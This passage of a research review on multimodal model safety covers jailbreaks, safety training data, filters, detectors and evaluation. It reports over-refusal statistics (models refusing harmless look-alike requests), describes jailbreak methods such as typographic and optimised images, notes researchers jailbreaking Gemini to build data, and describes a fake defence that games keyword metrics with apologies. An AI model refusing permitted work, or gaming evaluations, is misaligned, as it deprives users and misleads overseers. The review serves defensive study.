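Evidence from multimodal models suggests that visual grounding and refusal can at least coexist. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three models harmless questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain unless the image clearly supported an answer. On one set of everyday questions, the instruction raised the share that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 0% to 32%.

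They then measured how much the image affected the first token of each response:

visual influence = logit with the original image − logit with a corrupted image

The image still influenced the models when they declined to answer, which shows that it affected the decision to abstain but not that the models had identified the right answer. A second experiment provides better evidence that they had, because suppressing the internal activity associated with abstaining brought back answers based on the image. The models could evidently use the image and still decline. Since the questions were harmless and the instruction concerned uncertainty, the study doesn't show how the models would respond to a dangerous image.

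*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested harmful requests, but it uses "grounding" to mean the task of locating something in an image. The researchers presented each of 15,401 harmful items both as a question and as a request to locate something. Models refused the second form substantially less often, which shows that a model can refuse to discuss something and still agree to point it out. About 95% of the items concern social bias, so the result may not hold equally for requests about crime or weapons.

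### Why the results differ

Jin et al. and Mahmoud et al. may have reached opposite results partly because their models were not equally safe to begin with. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, so interfering with its internal activity could hardly make it safer. FigStep succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 82% of the time and relies on the model following a particular format, so interfering with the model's decoding could help much more. These differences could produce opposite results even if truthfulness had no special connection with safety in either case.

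This explains RLAIF-V less easily. LLaVA-1.5 had room to improve there too, but confused answers alone can't produce a score above 50. The AI feedback may have favoured cautious responses, and a model that learns to say less when unsure might do the same with harmful requests. Grounding pairs that rank one full description above another, like those in Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, would not teach that habit.

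The remaining difference is whether the model had already learned to refuse. Blind pairs did not help on their own, but they did when safety pairs were present. If better grounding mainly lets a model apply its existing refusals to what it sees, grounding pairs should make a model with strong refusals safer when the danger is in an image. In a model that rarely refuses, they would make harmful answers more accurate.

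## Training and filters aimed at harmful requests

Grounding pairs rarely show a model when to refuse. Safety training does this by adding harmful requests and suitable responses to the training data. It can make familiar attacks fail almost every time, but it often makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard, such as an extra instruction or a second model that checks its answers.

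### VLGuard's 3,000 examples

Zong and colleagues, who measured how visual tuning weakened LLaVA's refusals, also built a safety training set called VLGuard. It has 2,000 images from existing collections, including hateful memes, bad advertisements and dangerous objects. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images generated the requests and responses. Each of the 977 harmful images has one request, with a response explaining why the image is harmful. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has two requests, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. The model can't decide from these harmless images alone whether to refuse, so it has to consider the request.

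The researchers used VLGuard for supervised fine-tuning in two ways. The first mixed it into LLaVA's visual tuning data, where it made up 0.3% of the total. The second trained the finished model on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary samples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B after the second approach.

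| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (AdvBench) | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| The same text, with an order to begin by agreeing | 78.3% | 13.1% |
| Request written in an image (FigStep) | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Harmless image with a harmful request | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 0.2% |

In these figures, any response without a standard refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. Three people also compared responses to unsafe inputs in a small blind test, and they preferred the trained model's responses more than 90% of the time.

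VLGuard's images were essential, because refusals learned from text hardly carried over to images. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, the model refused every plain AdvBench request, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time.

Including images in the training data isn't enough either. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-Protector*, fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 harmful requests with generated pictures or written key phrases. Afterward, requests written in images succeeded slightly more often (63.6% of the time, up from 61.1%), and the model's MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 19.5. They suggest that images vary too much for such training to cover, but VLGuard succeeded with a twentieth as many examples. The quality of the responses is a more likely explanation, though neither study tested it. Pi and colleagues took the responses from a text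 dataset, so the responses could not refer to the pictures.

### SPA-VL's preference pairs

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger dataset that ranks responses instead of giving one to imitate. Each of its 100,788 samples has an image, a question, a better response and a worse one. The researchers searched a public collection of web images for 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about each image, then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Because Gemini normally avoids harmful content, the researchers had to jailbreak it to get the harder versions.

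Twelve models generated the responses. GPT-4V chose the better response in each pair for both harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An automatic classifier flagged 42% of the worse responses as unsafe, but also 12% of the better ones, so training on some of the pairs probably rewards a harmful answer.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and, separately, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a reward model. Both runs updated the projector and the language model but not the vision encoder. The first four rows below show attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench.

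| Input | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Generated picture | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Words in an image | 22.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Picture and words | 17.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| AdvBench text | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench, with an order to begin by agreeing | 99.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The starting figure of 98.1% for AdvBench is far higher than the 6.5% that Zong and colleagues found for the same model, probably because the prompts and judging differed. The DPO column matches the results for 30,000 training samples. The average over the four MM-SafetyBench forms was 0.6% with 30,000 samples and 1.5% with 90,000. Training on 1,000 samples barely changed the model.

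When the researchers froze the projector and trained only the language model with DPO, attacks combining a picture and words succeeded 5.4% of the time instead of 1.2%, while text results hardly changed. They suggest that training the projector helps the model detect harm in images, though the difference amounts to only a few responses. The choice of worse responses for the training pairs mattered more. With 10,000 pairs drawn only from the three safest models, AdvBench requests that ordered the model to agree still succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the pairs drew on all twelve models. Most of the gain from Bootstrapped Preference Optimization likewise came from having bad responses to compare with good ones.

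### A limit on harm in Safe RLHF-V

GPT-4V's single verdict in SPA-VL combines two qualities that often conflict, since a bare refusal is safe but unhelpful. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, separated them. In their dataset, BeaverTails-V, each pair of responses has one label for the more helpful response and another for the safer one, along with grades for how severe any harm is. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the safety labels. A cost above zero means that a response is harmful. The goal is:

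maximise over θ: E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0

Here x is the image and request, and y is the model's response. To make this trainable, the method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

J_R and J_C are the average reward and cost of the model's responses. During training, λ changes as follows:

λ ← λ + a · (J_C(θ) − b), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum

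The permitted cost is b, and a is the step size. If λ is 1, a is 0.1 and b is 0, an average cost of 2 would raise λ to 1.2, while an average cost of −1 would lower it to 0.9. The penalty for harm grows while the model exceeds the limit, and once the model is within it, training can concentrate on helpfulness. The maximum stops λ from growing so large that training collapses. When Ji and colleagues kept λ fixed instead, the results depended heavily on the value they chose.

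The penalty is weaker than the original goal, which requires every response to stay within the limit. J_C is an average, so many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones, and an attacker only needs to find those few.

Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with those of the original model, so 50% means no change. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons after Safe RLHF-V. Its safety win rate was 23.5% after DPO on the helpfulness labels alone and 95.7% after PPO on the safety labels alone. Safe RLHF-V therefore sacrificed much of the possible safety gain on this test for helpfulness.

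The comparison also included RLHF-V, which trains models on human corrections of hallucinations and is unrelated despite its name. This is a rare test of how grounding training affects safety. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's response safer than the original model's.

| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 56.2% | 45.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 68.7% | 49.1% |
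| SPA-VL | 34.1% | 32.2% |
| VLGuard | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| VLSBench | 31.1% | 39.1% |

Eight of the ten figures are below 50%, some only slightly. LLaVA-1.5 also lost most of its helpfulness comparisons, so its responses may have become worse overall. That explanation fits Qwen2-VL less well, because it became more helpful on three of the five sets but less safe on all five. For RLAIF-V, by contrast, training against hallucination was associated with a higher jailbreak score. Win rates don't measure how many responses were harmful, but these are a reason not to assume that training against hallucination is harmless.

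### Accuracy and safety in MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put both kinds of preference into one dataset. More than 50 people scored responses to 29,997 requests for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and then ranked the responses overall. The rankings produced more than 120,000 preference pairs. Only 1,999 of the requests concern safety, and many of those come from VLGuard.

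Training used a version of DPO that relies more on pairs with a clear winner. It replaces the constant η in the DPO loss with:

η(δ) = η₀ · [1 + w · (1 − exp(−kδ))]

Here δ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, w controls how much η grows, and k controls how quickly. If w is 0.5, η ranges from its starting value η₀, when the scores are equal, to 1.5η₀.

The training greatly reduced jailbreaks of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The success rate of one set of multimodal jailbreaks fell from 41.2% to 8.3%, and refusals rose from 62.0% to 88.3%, so the model was declining these requests and not just giving confused answers. The success rate of typographic attacks fell from 5.8% to zero, but in the version with 0.5 billion parameters it rose from 26.3% to 35.2%.

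### Training models to reason about safety

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) cites evidence that teaching a multimodal model to reason this way can substantially weaken its safety. One remedy is to train the model on examples of reasoning that considers possible harm. Developers usually get these examples from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1.

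In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that this remedy leads models to refuse many harmless requests. They trained LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model, on several safety datasets and tested it on harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. One harmless request pairs the text "Shoot!!" with a picture of a basketball game.

| Training of LLaVA-CoT | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
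|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard, without reasoning | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| MSR-Align, reasoning by another model | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety, reasoning by another model | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| SGSA, the model's own reasoning | 1.7% | 55.9% |

SGSA is their own method. It has the model write its own training examples, because another model's examples also teach that model's style and its threshold for refusing. The difficulty is that an unsafe model would write unsafe examples, so it needs guidance, and the guidance has to cover two steps:

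p(reasoning, answer | x) = p(reasoning | x) · p(answer | x, reasoning)

In tests with FigStep, hints about the danger made the model's reasoning safer, but the model could still give a harmful answer. Guiding only the answer could leave the reasoning unsafe. SGSA therefore has the model draft its reasoning, revise it with a hint about the harm, and then write an answer with separate guidance. For harmless inputs, the model writes its examples without guidance. The final step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these examples.

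SGSA has the best balance in the table, but the model refused over half of the harmless requests after training, compared with under a third before.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity during the first few steps of reasoning and reports that this restores safety without harming the reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that training text models to reason about malicious intent has only partly reduced over-refusal. Its method rewards a small text model for exploring risky interpretations of a request and then for returning to a safe answer, so that the model doesn't refuse at the first sign of danger.

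### How harmless words become reasons to refuse

A harmful request usually consists mostly of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this request can associate refusing with the fakery, but also with harmless cues like "create a video" or even "Can you help me", which the researchers call refusal triggers.

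Researchers tested this idea in text models by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A version of Llama-3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned requests. When ordinary examples were mixed into the training, it refused 71.4%, or 45.4% if the cleaned requests were less like the originals in wording and detail.

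Their remedy is to train on harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones. They compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general dataset.

| Training of the Llama-3 model | Maths problems refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 10% | 85.7% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary examples | 95.8% | 96% | 1.4% |
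| Harmful requests and matched examples | 1.0% | 56% | 8.0% |

The look-alikes come from JailbreakBench and the attacks from SorryBench. Matched examples almost eliminated refusals of maths problems, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often. The model still refused more than half of the look-alikes.

Multimodal training can create the same problem. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard without any ordinary samples, the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Its average score on ordinary vision benchmarks did not fall, so those benchmarks would not have shown the damage. Adding 5,000 ordinary samples raised the share to 80.8%.

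VLGuard's design may also contribute. It pairs harmless images with both harmful and harmless requests, but every harmful image comes with a single request and an explanation of the harm. A model could learn from this to object whenever an image looks alarming. That would fit the 97.4% refusal rate that Yousaf and colleagues found, although they used a different model and harder questions.

Models that rely on surface cues also let harmful requests through. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) replaced the unsafe text accompanying the harmful images in HADES with neutral wording, and every model tested refused less often. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because neutral wording makes the user's intention less clear. But a model that detected the danger in the image should have depended less on the text.

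### Images that add little, and attacks left out

A model learns little about images from a multimodal safety dataset if the text alone reveals the danger. Ji and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2-VL-7B the requests from three datasets with and without their images. Adding the images raised the attack success rate from 4.0% to 10.8% for SPA-VL, from 0.2% to 12.1% for MM-SafetyBench and from 3.6% to 27.6% for BeaverTails-V. They conclude that images contribute little to the harm in the two older datasets and more in their own, BeaverTails-V.

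Even a blank image can make a model refuse less often, and the test did not separate this effect from the effect of an image's content. Repeating the test with irrelevant pictures would have done so. The advantage of BeaverTails-V was also much smaller with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where its images added 21.6 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for SPA-VL and 19.2 for MM-SafetyBench.

Safety training carries over to some new cases, which partly answers another objection, that no dataset can include every attack. Zong and colleagues removed all the privacy examples from a subset of VLGuard, and a model trained on what remained still refused every harmful privacy-related image in the test set. Training on VLGuard also defeated FigStep, although none of the dataset's images came from a collection of jailbreaks.

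Training is less effective against optimised images. Zong and colleagues found that these images still made their trained models more harmful, though less so than the originals. They also often succeeded against VLGuard-trained models in the SafeMLLM tests. In *MM-RLHF*, training that nearly eliminated several jailbreaks of the 7B model slightly raised the success rate of targeted adversarial attacks, from 37% to 40%. Adversarial training directly addresses this weakness.

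### Checking the answer after the model writes it

MLLM-Protector, by several of the researchers behind Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, checks a multimodal model's output without changing the model. To show why this is needed, Pi and colleagues measured LLaVA's perplexity, which is lower for responses that the model is more likely to give. With text alone, harmless responses had a perplexity of 1.24 and harmful ones 1.93. With a picture and words in an image, harmful responses became more likely than harmless ones, with perplexities of 1.60 and 1.99 respectively. Pi and colleagues compare images to a foreign language that safety training never covered.

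Their safeguard has two parts. A harm detector, built from a language model with 3 billion parameters, reads only the response and scores how harmful it is. If it flags the response, a corrector with 7 billion parameters reads the response and the user's text, then writes a harmless version. Neither part sees the image, so both work with any multimodal model, and an attacker can't disturb the detector directly by altering pixels.

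| Attack on LLaVA-7B | Without MLLM-Protector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| Generated picture | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Words in an image | 61.1% | 6.7% |
| Picture and words | 61.1% | 13.1% |
| FigStep | 79.3% | 6.3% |

The averages hide one clear failure. For pornography requests that used a picture and words, attacks still succeeded 42.2% of the time.

The detector adds one quick pass over each response, and the corrector runs only on responses the detector flags. False alarms are a bigger problem than this extra computation. In a separate test, the detector caught 99.9% of harmful responses in conversations about images but wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. The model's benchmark scores hardly changed, perhaps because the corrector rewrites a response instead of blocking it.

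A detector that checks only the response can also miss harmful answers. In the example of the colleague's desk, "It's on the yellow note" looks innocent without the user's request for someone else's password.

Beaver-Guard-V, the filter that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails-V, checks both the request and the response. It classified 85% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones. Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision, an existing filter, classified 64% correctly and wrongly flagged 71% of the safe ones. When Beaver-Guard-V rejects a response, the multimodal model generates a new one. Attack success fell with each additional round, up to the five tested, but every retry requires generating another full answer.

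### Protective prompts

A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to add an instruction to the user's request. AdaShield instructs the model to check both the image and the text for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. The basic version uses fixed wording. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes an adaptive version, in which another language model rewrites the instruction for different kinds of attack. The system picks the most suitable wording for each input. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can also skip the instruction when an input doesn't resemble any of its stored attacks. This limits over-refusal but could leave the model unprotected against an unfamiliar attack.

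*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested six models and found that the fixed instruction lowered the average success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks from 22.2% to 3.5%, while the adaptive version lowered it to 2.0%. Liu and colleagues, who built MM-SafetyBench, compared their safety prompt with MLLM-Protector on LLaVA. The prompt did better in five of eight categories of harm, MLLM-Protector did better in two, and they tied in one. The prompt's largest advantage was on pornography, where it cut the success rate to 11.9%.

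A prompt telling a model to refuse works only if the model is already able to refuse, and it may work less well when the request is in an image. Yousaf and colleagues told LLaVA-CoT that the input was harmful and that it should refuse. This cut the attack success rate from 55.6% to zero for requests in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for the same requests written in images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its multimodal reasoning when there is no image, but the model still complied with about half of the image requests despite the warning.

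### Detectors for unfamiliar attacks

A detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss new ones. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector without any jailbreaks. It detects attacks from the multimodal model's internal activity before the model answers.

A simple classifier at each layer first estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. For a model with 32 layers, this gives up to 32 probabilities, which form a vector S. A small network then compresses S and tries to reconstruct it. Since this network has trained only on safe inputs, it should reconstruct their patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the error is too large:

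‖Ŝ − S‖² > τ

Ŝ is the reconstruction and τ is the chosen threshold. The idea works if a jailbreak changes the model's answer but leaves traces of the harmful request in earlier layers. Liang and colleagues found such traces. The probabilities for jailbreaks generally fell between those for safe inputs and those for openly harmful ones.

They tested five attacks on three models, including optimised images. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random safe input. Their detector averaged 0.9999 on each model, while the best existing detector for each model averaged between 0.87 and 0.95. Detection took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input. The detector needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company can use it on its own model but a customer usually can't.

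The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the detector recognises harm. The safe training inputs were simple questions about scenes, and the unsafe ones were requests from AdvBench. The two sets also differ in subject and style, and the detector may have learned those differences. When the researchers used more varied safe questions from MM-Vet v2, the averages fell to between 0.97 and 0.98. Neither test focused on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

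Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them but flags 1% of the harmless inputs. It would flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Liang and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to hide the traces it looks for.

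### Training grounding and safety together

*MM-RLHF* shows that a single training run can improve both safety and grounding. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the average of its unsafe-behaviour measures fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and the share of Object HalBench responses containing a hallucination fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. On MMHalBench, the hallucination rate stayed at 38.5%, although the overall score rose. Safety improved far more than grounding, even though only one in fifteen training requests concerned safety.

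The model also became worse at identifying risks in images, with its score falling from 82% to 76%. Since it refused more often despite this, better perception of danger is unlikely to explain the safety gain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not train a version on only one kind of preference, so their results don't show whether the two kinds helped or hindered each other. Blind Preference Optimization comes closer to that comparison. It found that the pairs meant to make the model use the image helped only when combined with safety pairs.

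The simplest way to combine them is to add the two losses:

L = L_grounding + μ · L_safety

The weight μ sets the importance of safety. The two terms conflict if a grounding pair rewards an accurate answer to a harmful request. Developers can avoid this by making the better response both accurate and harmless. They can also match each harmful request with a harmless one about the same picture, as VLGuard does for its harmless images. The desk photograph could supply four such pairs:

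| Request | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| How can I read her email while she's out? | Mentions the note but declines to help | Gives the location of the password |
| How can I read her email while she's out? | Mentions the note but declines to help | Declines, and mentions a telephone that isn't there |
| What colour is the note? | Yellow | Blue |
| What colour is the note? | Yellow | Declines to answer |

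The last pair matters because the other three never penalise an unnecessary refusal. Choosing μ would still be difficult, since Ji and colleagues found that a fixed weight on safety made their results unstable. Their adjustable λ could replace μ, with visual accuracy added to the reward and harm kept as the cost, but they tested λ only with helpfulness as the reward.

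## How to test a grounded model for harmful responses

Developers who train for grounding and safety together need to measure harm separately, because a model's accuracy doesn't show how it handles harmful requests. An answer that correctly located a colleague's password would contain no errors under Object HalBench. MM-Vet's questions are harmless, so they give the model no reason to refuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on two models released in August, shows that accuracy can improve without a clear change in safety. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts, but its safety scores did not change by a statistically significant amount in tests that combined images with disallowed requests. This is only indirect evidence about visual grounding, because the factual errors were mistakes that a grader with web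 access could find, not misdescriptions of pictures.

### What the test has to contain

The harmful requests in a test must be ones a model could answer harmfully. To build *SafeBench* (unrelated to the FigStep question set of the same name), Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored candidate requests on whether they were feasible, how much harm they could do and whether they suited a multimodal model. They kept the best 100 of 1,000 candidates for each of 23 kinds of risk. A request to paralyse the world's power grid by mind control fails because no answer could help anyone do it. "Should schools ban bullying?" also fails because it is neutral, even though it touches on violence.

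Some of the requests should also be impossible to judge without the image. The VLSafe benchmark pairs harmful requests with ordinary photographs. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave only the text of these requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. Attacks succeeded just 0.7% of the time, so a model could do well on VLSafe without using the photographs. Testers can run the same check on their own requests to find the ones that are recognizably harmful from the text alone.

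Guo and colleagues sort inputs by whether the image and the text are each harmful, and expect a refusal unless both are harmless. A model that followed this rule would wrongly refuse a moderator who asks what a hateful meme means. It would also answer split requests such as the one about the colleague's desk. Testers therefore need to label the whole input as well as its parts.

Every harmful request also needs a harmless twin that resembles it closely, to measure over-refusal.

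| Input | Harmful request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How to read a colleague's email secretly | How to share your own inbox with a colleague |
| Typographic image | The same request, written in an image | The twin, in the same lettering and layout |
| Split between image and text | The desk photograph, with "How can I read her email while she's out?" | The same question, but the note in the photograph asks the user to check her inbox |
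| Optimised image | An image optimised to make the model comply, with a harmful request | The same image with a harmless question |

The split pair is the most informative about grounding, because only the note in the photograph distinguishes the harmful request from the harmless one.

### Four responses and two verdicts

The simplest way to judge responses is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a successful attack. A classifier, a general-purpose model or a person can instead decide whether each response helps someone cause harm. These four invented replies to the desk request show how much the two methods can disagree.

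| Response | Keyword match | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Safe | Safe |
| "Her email is private, so ask her first." | Successful attack | Safe |
| "There is a laptop on the desk." | Successful attack | Safe |
| "I'm sorry to say it's on the yellow note." | Safe | Successful attack |

The attack success rate is 50% by keyword and 25% by harm, and the two methods agree on only one response. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

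κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. Here the observed agreement is 0.25. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.5, so kappa is −0.5.

Automated judges can disagree badly in practice. Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, across several models and benchmarks. Most of the kappas were negative or close to zero, meaning the two methods agreed little or no more often than expected by chance. These values don't show which method was wrong. Llama-Guard reads only text, so it may have misunderstood requests that were partly in an image.

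Keyword matching is known to miss refusals phrased in unusual words. Guo and colleagues gave the text model Qwen2.5-14B harmful requests from VLGuard, first without image captions and then with them. The attack success rate measured by keywords rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. When they read the responses, they found that the model had often declined without using a standard phrase.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open Gemma models, measured how much counting every non-refusal as a success overstates the rate of harmful responses. This method overstated the rate by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks used on the model they were made for, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from another model. A reported rate of 48% could therefore mean a true rate of about 20% in the first case, or less than 10% in the second.

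Classifiers trained to recognise harm also make mistakes. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports results for five classifiers on PolyGuard, a set of text prompts and responses. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 on responses, and all five scored higher on prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of items it flags that are actually harmful. A classifier with an F1 of 0.75 might miss a quarter of harmful responses, and a quarter of the responses it flags might be harmless.

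General-purpose models can follow more detailed instructions. Yousaf and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge whether a response enables harm, whatever its tone. Their instructions count a response as safe if it refuses, deflects, gives generic information, or addresses only the harmless surface of a request. This is sensible for measuring harm, but it doesn't distinguish refusing from misunderstanding a picture, a difference that mattered in the results for LLaVA-RLHF. A test of grounded models therefore needs at least three labels: harmful, refused, and neither.

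The judge also needs to see the image and the request, not just the response. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains judges to label the image, the request and the response separately, and gives the response judge the image and the request as context.

Ying and colleagues had five language models discuss each response and reach a joint verdict. This should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that all five share. People usually judge responses better, but they are slow and expensive, and their judgements vary with their culture and personal views.

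A practical compromise is to have a model judge every response and people check a random sample. The sample shows how often the judge is wrong, which allows a correction:

true rate ≈ (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 30% of responses as harmful. If the sample shows that it catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the true rate is about (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 29%. Testers should check a separate sample for each model, because grounding training can make answers more specific. If the judge wrongly flags safe answers more often when they are detailed, the grounded model would look more harmful than it is.

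### Why attacks and defences both look easy

Guo and colleagues asked why multimodal models seemed both easy to attack and easy to defend. Simple attacks worked against all six open models they tested, with success rates of 32% to 66% for FigStep and 60% to 87% for MM-SafetyBench. Yet simple defences, such as fine-tuning on VLGuard or adding AdaShield's instruction, had brought the rates on such benchmarks close to zero.

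Guo and colleagues conclude that images make models vulnerable to these attacks and that forgetting safety training does not. In their plots of internal representations, safe and unsafe requests formed separate groups in the original language model. After visual tuning, the groups stayed mostly separate for text-only input but overlapped when the input included an image. The plots support the claim about images better than the claim about forgetting, because Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that models also complied with harmful text requests more often after visual tuning.

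The counting method probably also made some attacks look stronger. For MM-SafetyBench's generated pictures, Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 86.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 45.4% in the benchmark's original paper. Their rates for the three kinds of image are also within half a percentage point of each other, whereas the original paper found large differences. Keyword matching would produce this pattern, since it counts a confused response to a picture as a success. Baselines vary even within their paper, which lists FigStep rates of 53.2%, 70.5% and 92.9% for undefended LLaVA-1.5-13B, the last two copied from papers that proposed defences.

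The defences look strong partly because the defended models refuse too much. Guo and colleagues asked these models to describe safe pictures and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions that had been rewritten to remove the harm, and the models refused many of both. Some of the rewritten questions no longer made sense without their pictures, so a few of those refusals were reasonable, but the models had no such reason to refuse to describe safe pictures.

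The results of Yousaf and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much over-refusal flatters a defence. A simple balanced score gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests:

balanced score = ½ · [ (100 − attack success rate) + share of harmless requests answered ]

A model that refused everything would get a balanced score of 50, and so would one that complied with everything. Training on VLGuard gave LLaVA-CoT the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, but it also gave the model the lowest balanced score, 51, because the model refused nearly all the harmless requests. The untrained model scored 56, and the version trained with SGSA scored 71. The harmless requests were deliberately hard, and a developer worried about severe harm might reasonably give them less weight, but the attack success rate alone would not have shown that the model was refusing them.

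Guo and colleagues also built a fake defence to expose the weakness of keyword matching. They instructed three models to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question. The measured success rate of the FigStep attack fell almost to zero. On the harmless questions of MM-Vet, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, but InternVL2, the strongest of the three models, lost only a little accuracy because it was still answering the questions before apologising.

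### Four versions of one model

To test directly whether grounding affects safety, researchers could train one starting model in four ways and give every version the same requests. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 275 requests, but they used blind pairs instead of ordinary grounding pairs, and they trained the combined version on more comparisons than the others.

Neutral pairs can keep the amount of training equal. In a neutral pair, both responses are accurate and harmless, but one is better written.

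| Version | Grounding pairs | Safety pairs | Neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Grounding | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Safety | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Without neutral pairs, the combined version would have to train for twice as long or train on half as many pairs of each kind. Also testing the starting model, before any preference training, would show whether that training affects refusals regardless of what the pairs contain.

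The four versions give two estimates of what grounding does:

effect without safety pairs = rate(grounding) − rate(neither)

effect with safety pairs = rate(both) − rate(safety)

If grounding mainly helps a model apply refusals it has already learned, the second effect should be a drop in harmful responses and the first should be close to zero. The three labels help to explain any change. If the model refuses more of the dangerous pictures but no more of their harmless twins, it has become better at recognising danger. If it gives fewer "neither" responses and more harmful ones, it has become better at reading the attacker's request.

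Testers also need to confirm that the grounding pairs improved visual grounding, using both a hallucination benchmark and a test of how much the model relies on language priors instead of the image, such as VLind-Bench. Otherwise, an unchanged attack success rate would not show whether better grounding affects safety.

Testers should optimise new images against each version of the model, with the same number of steps, and give any program that rewords requests the same number of attempts on each. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an optimised image was much less effective on a near-copy of the model it was made for. If testers reused images optimised on the starting model, all four versions could look safer just because their weights had changed.

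The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

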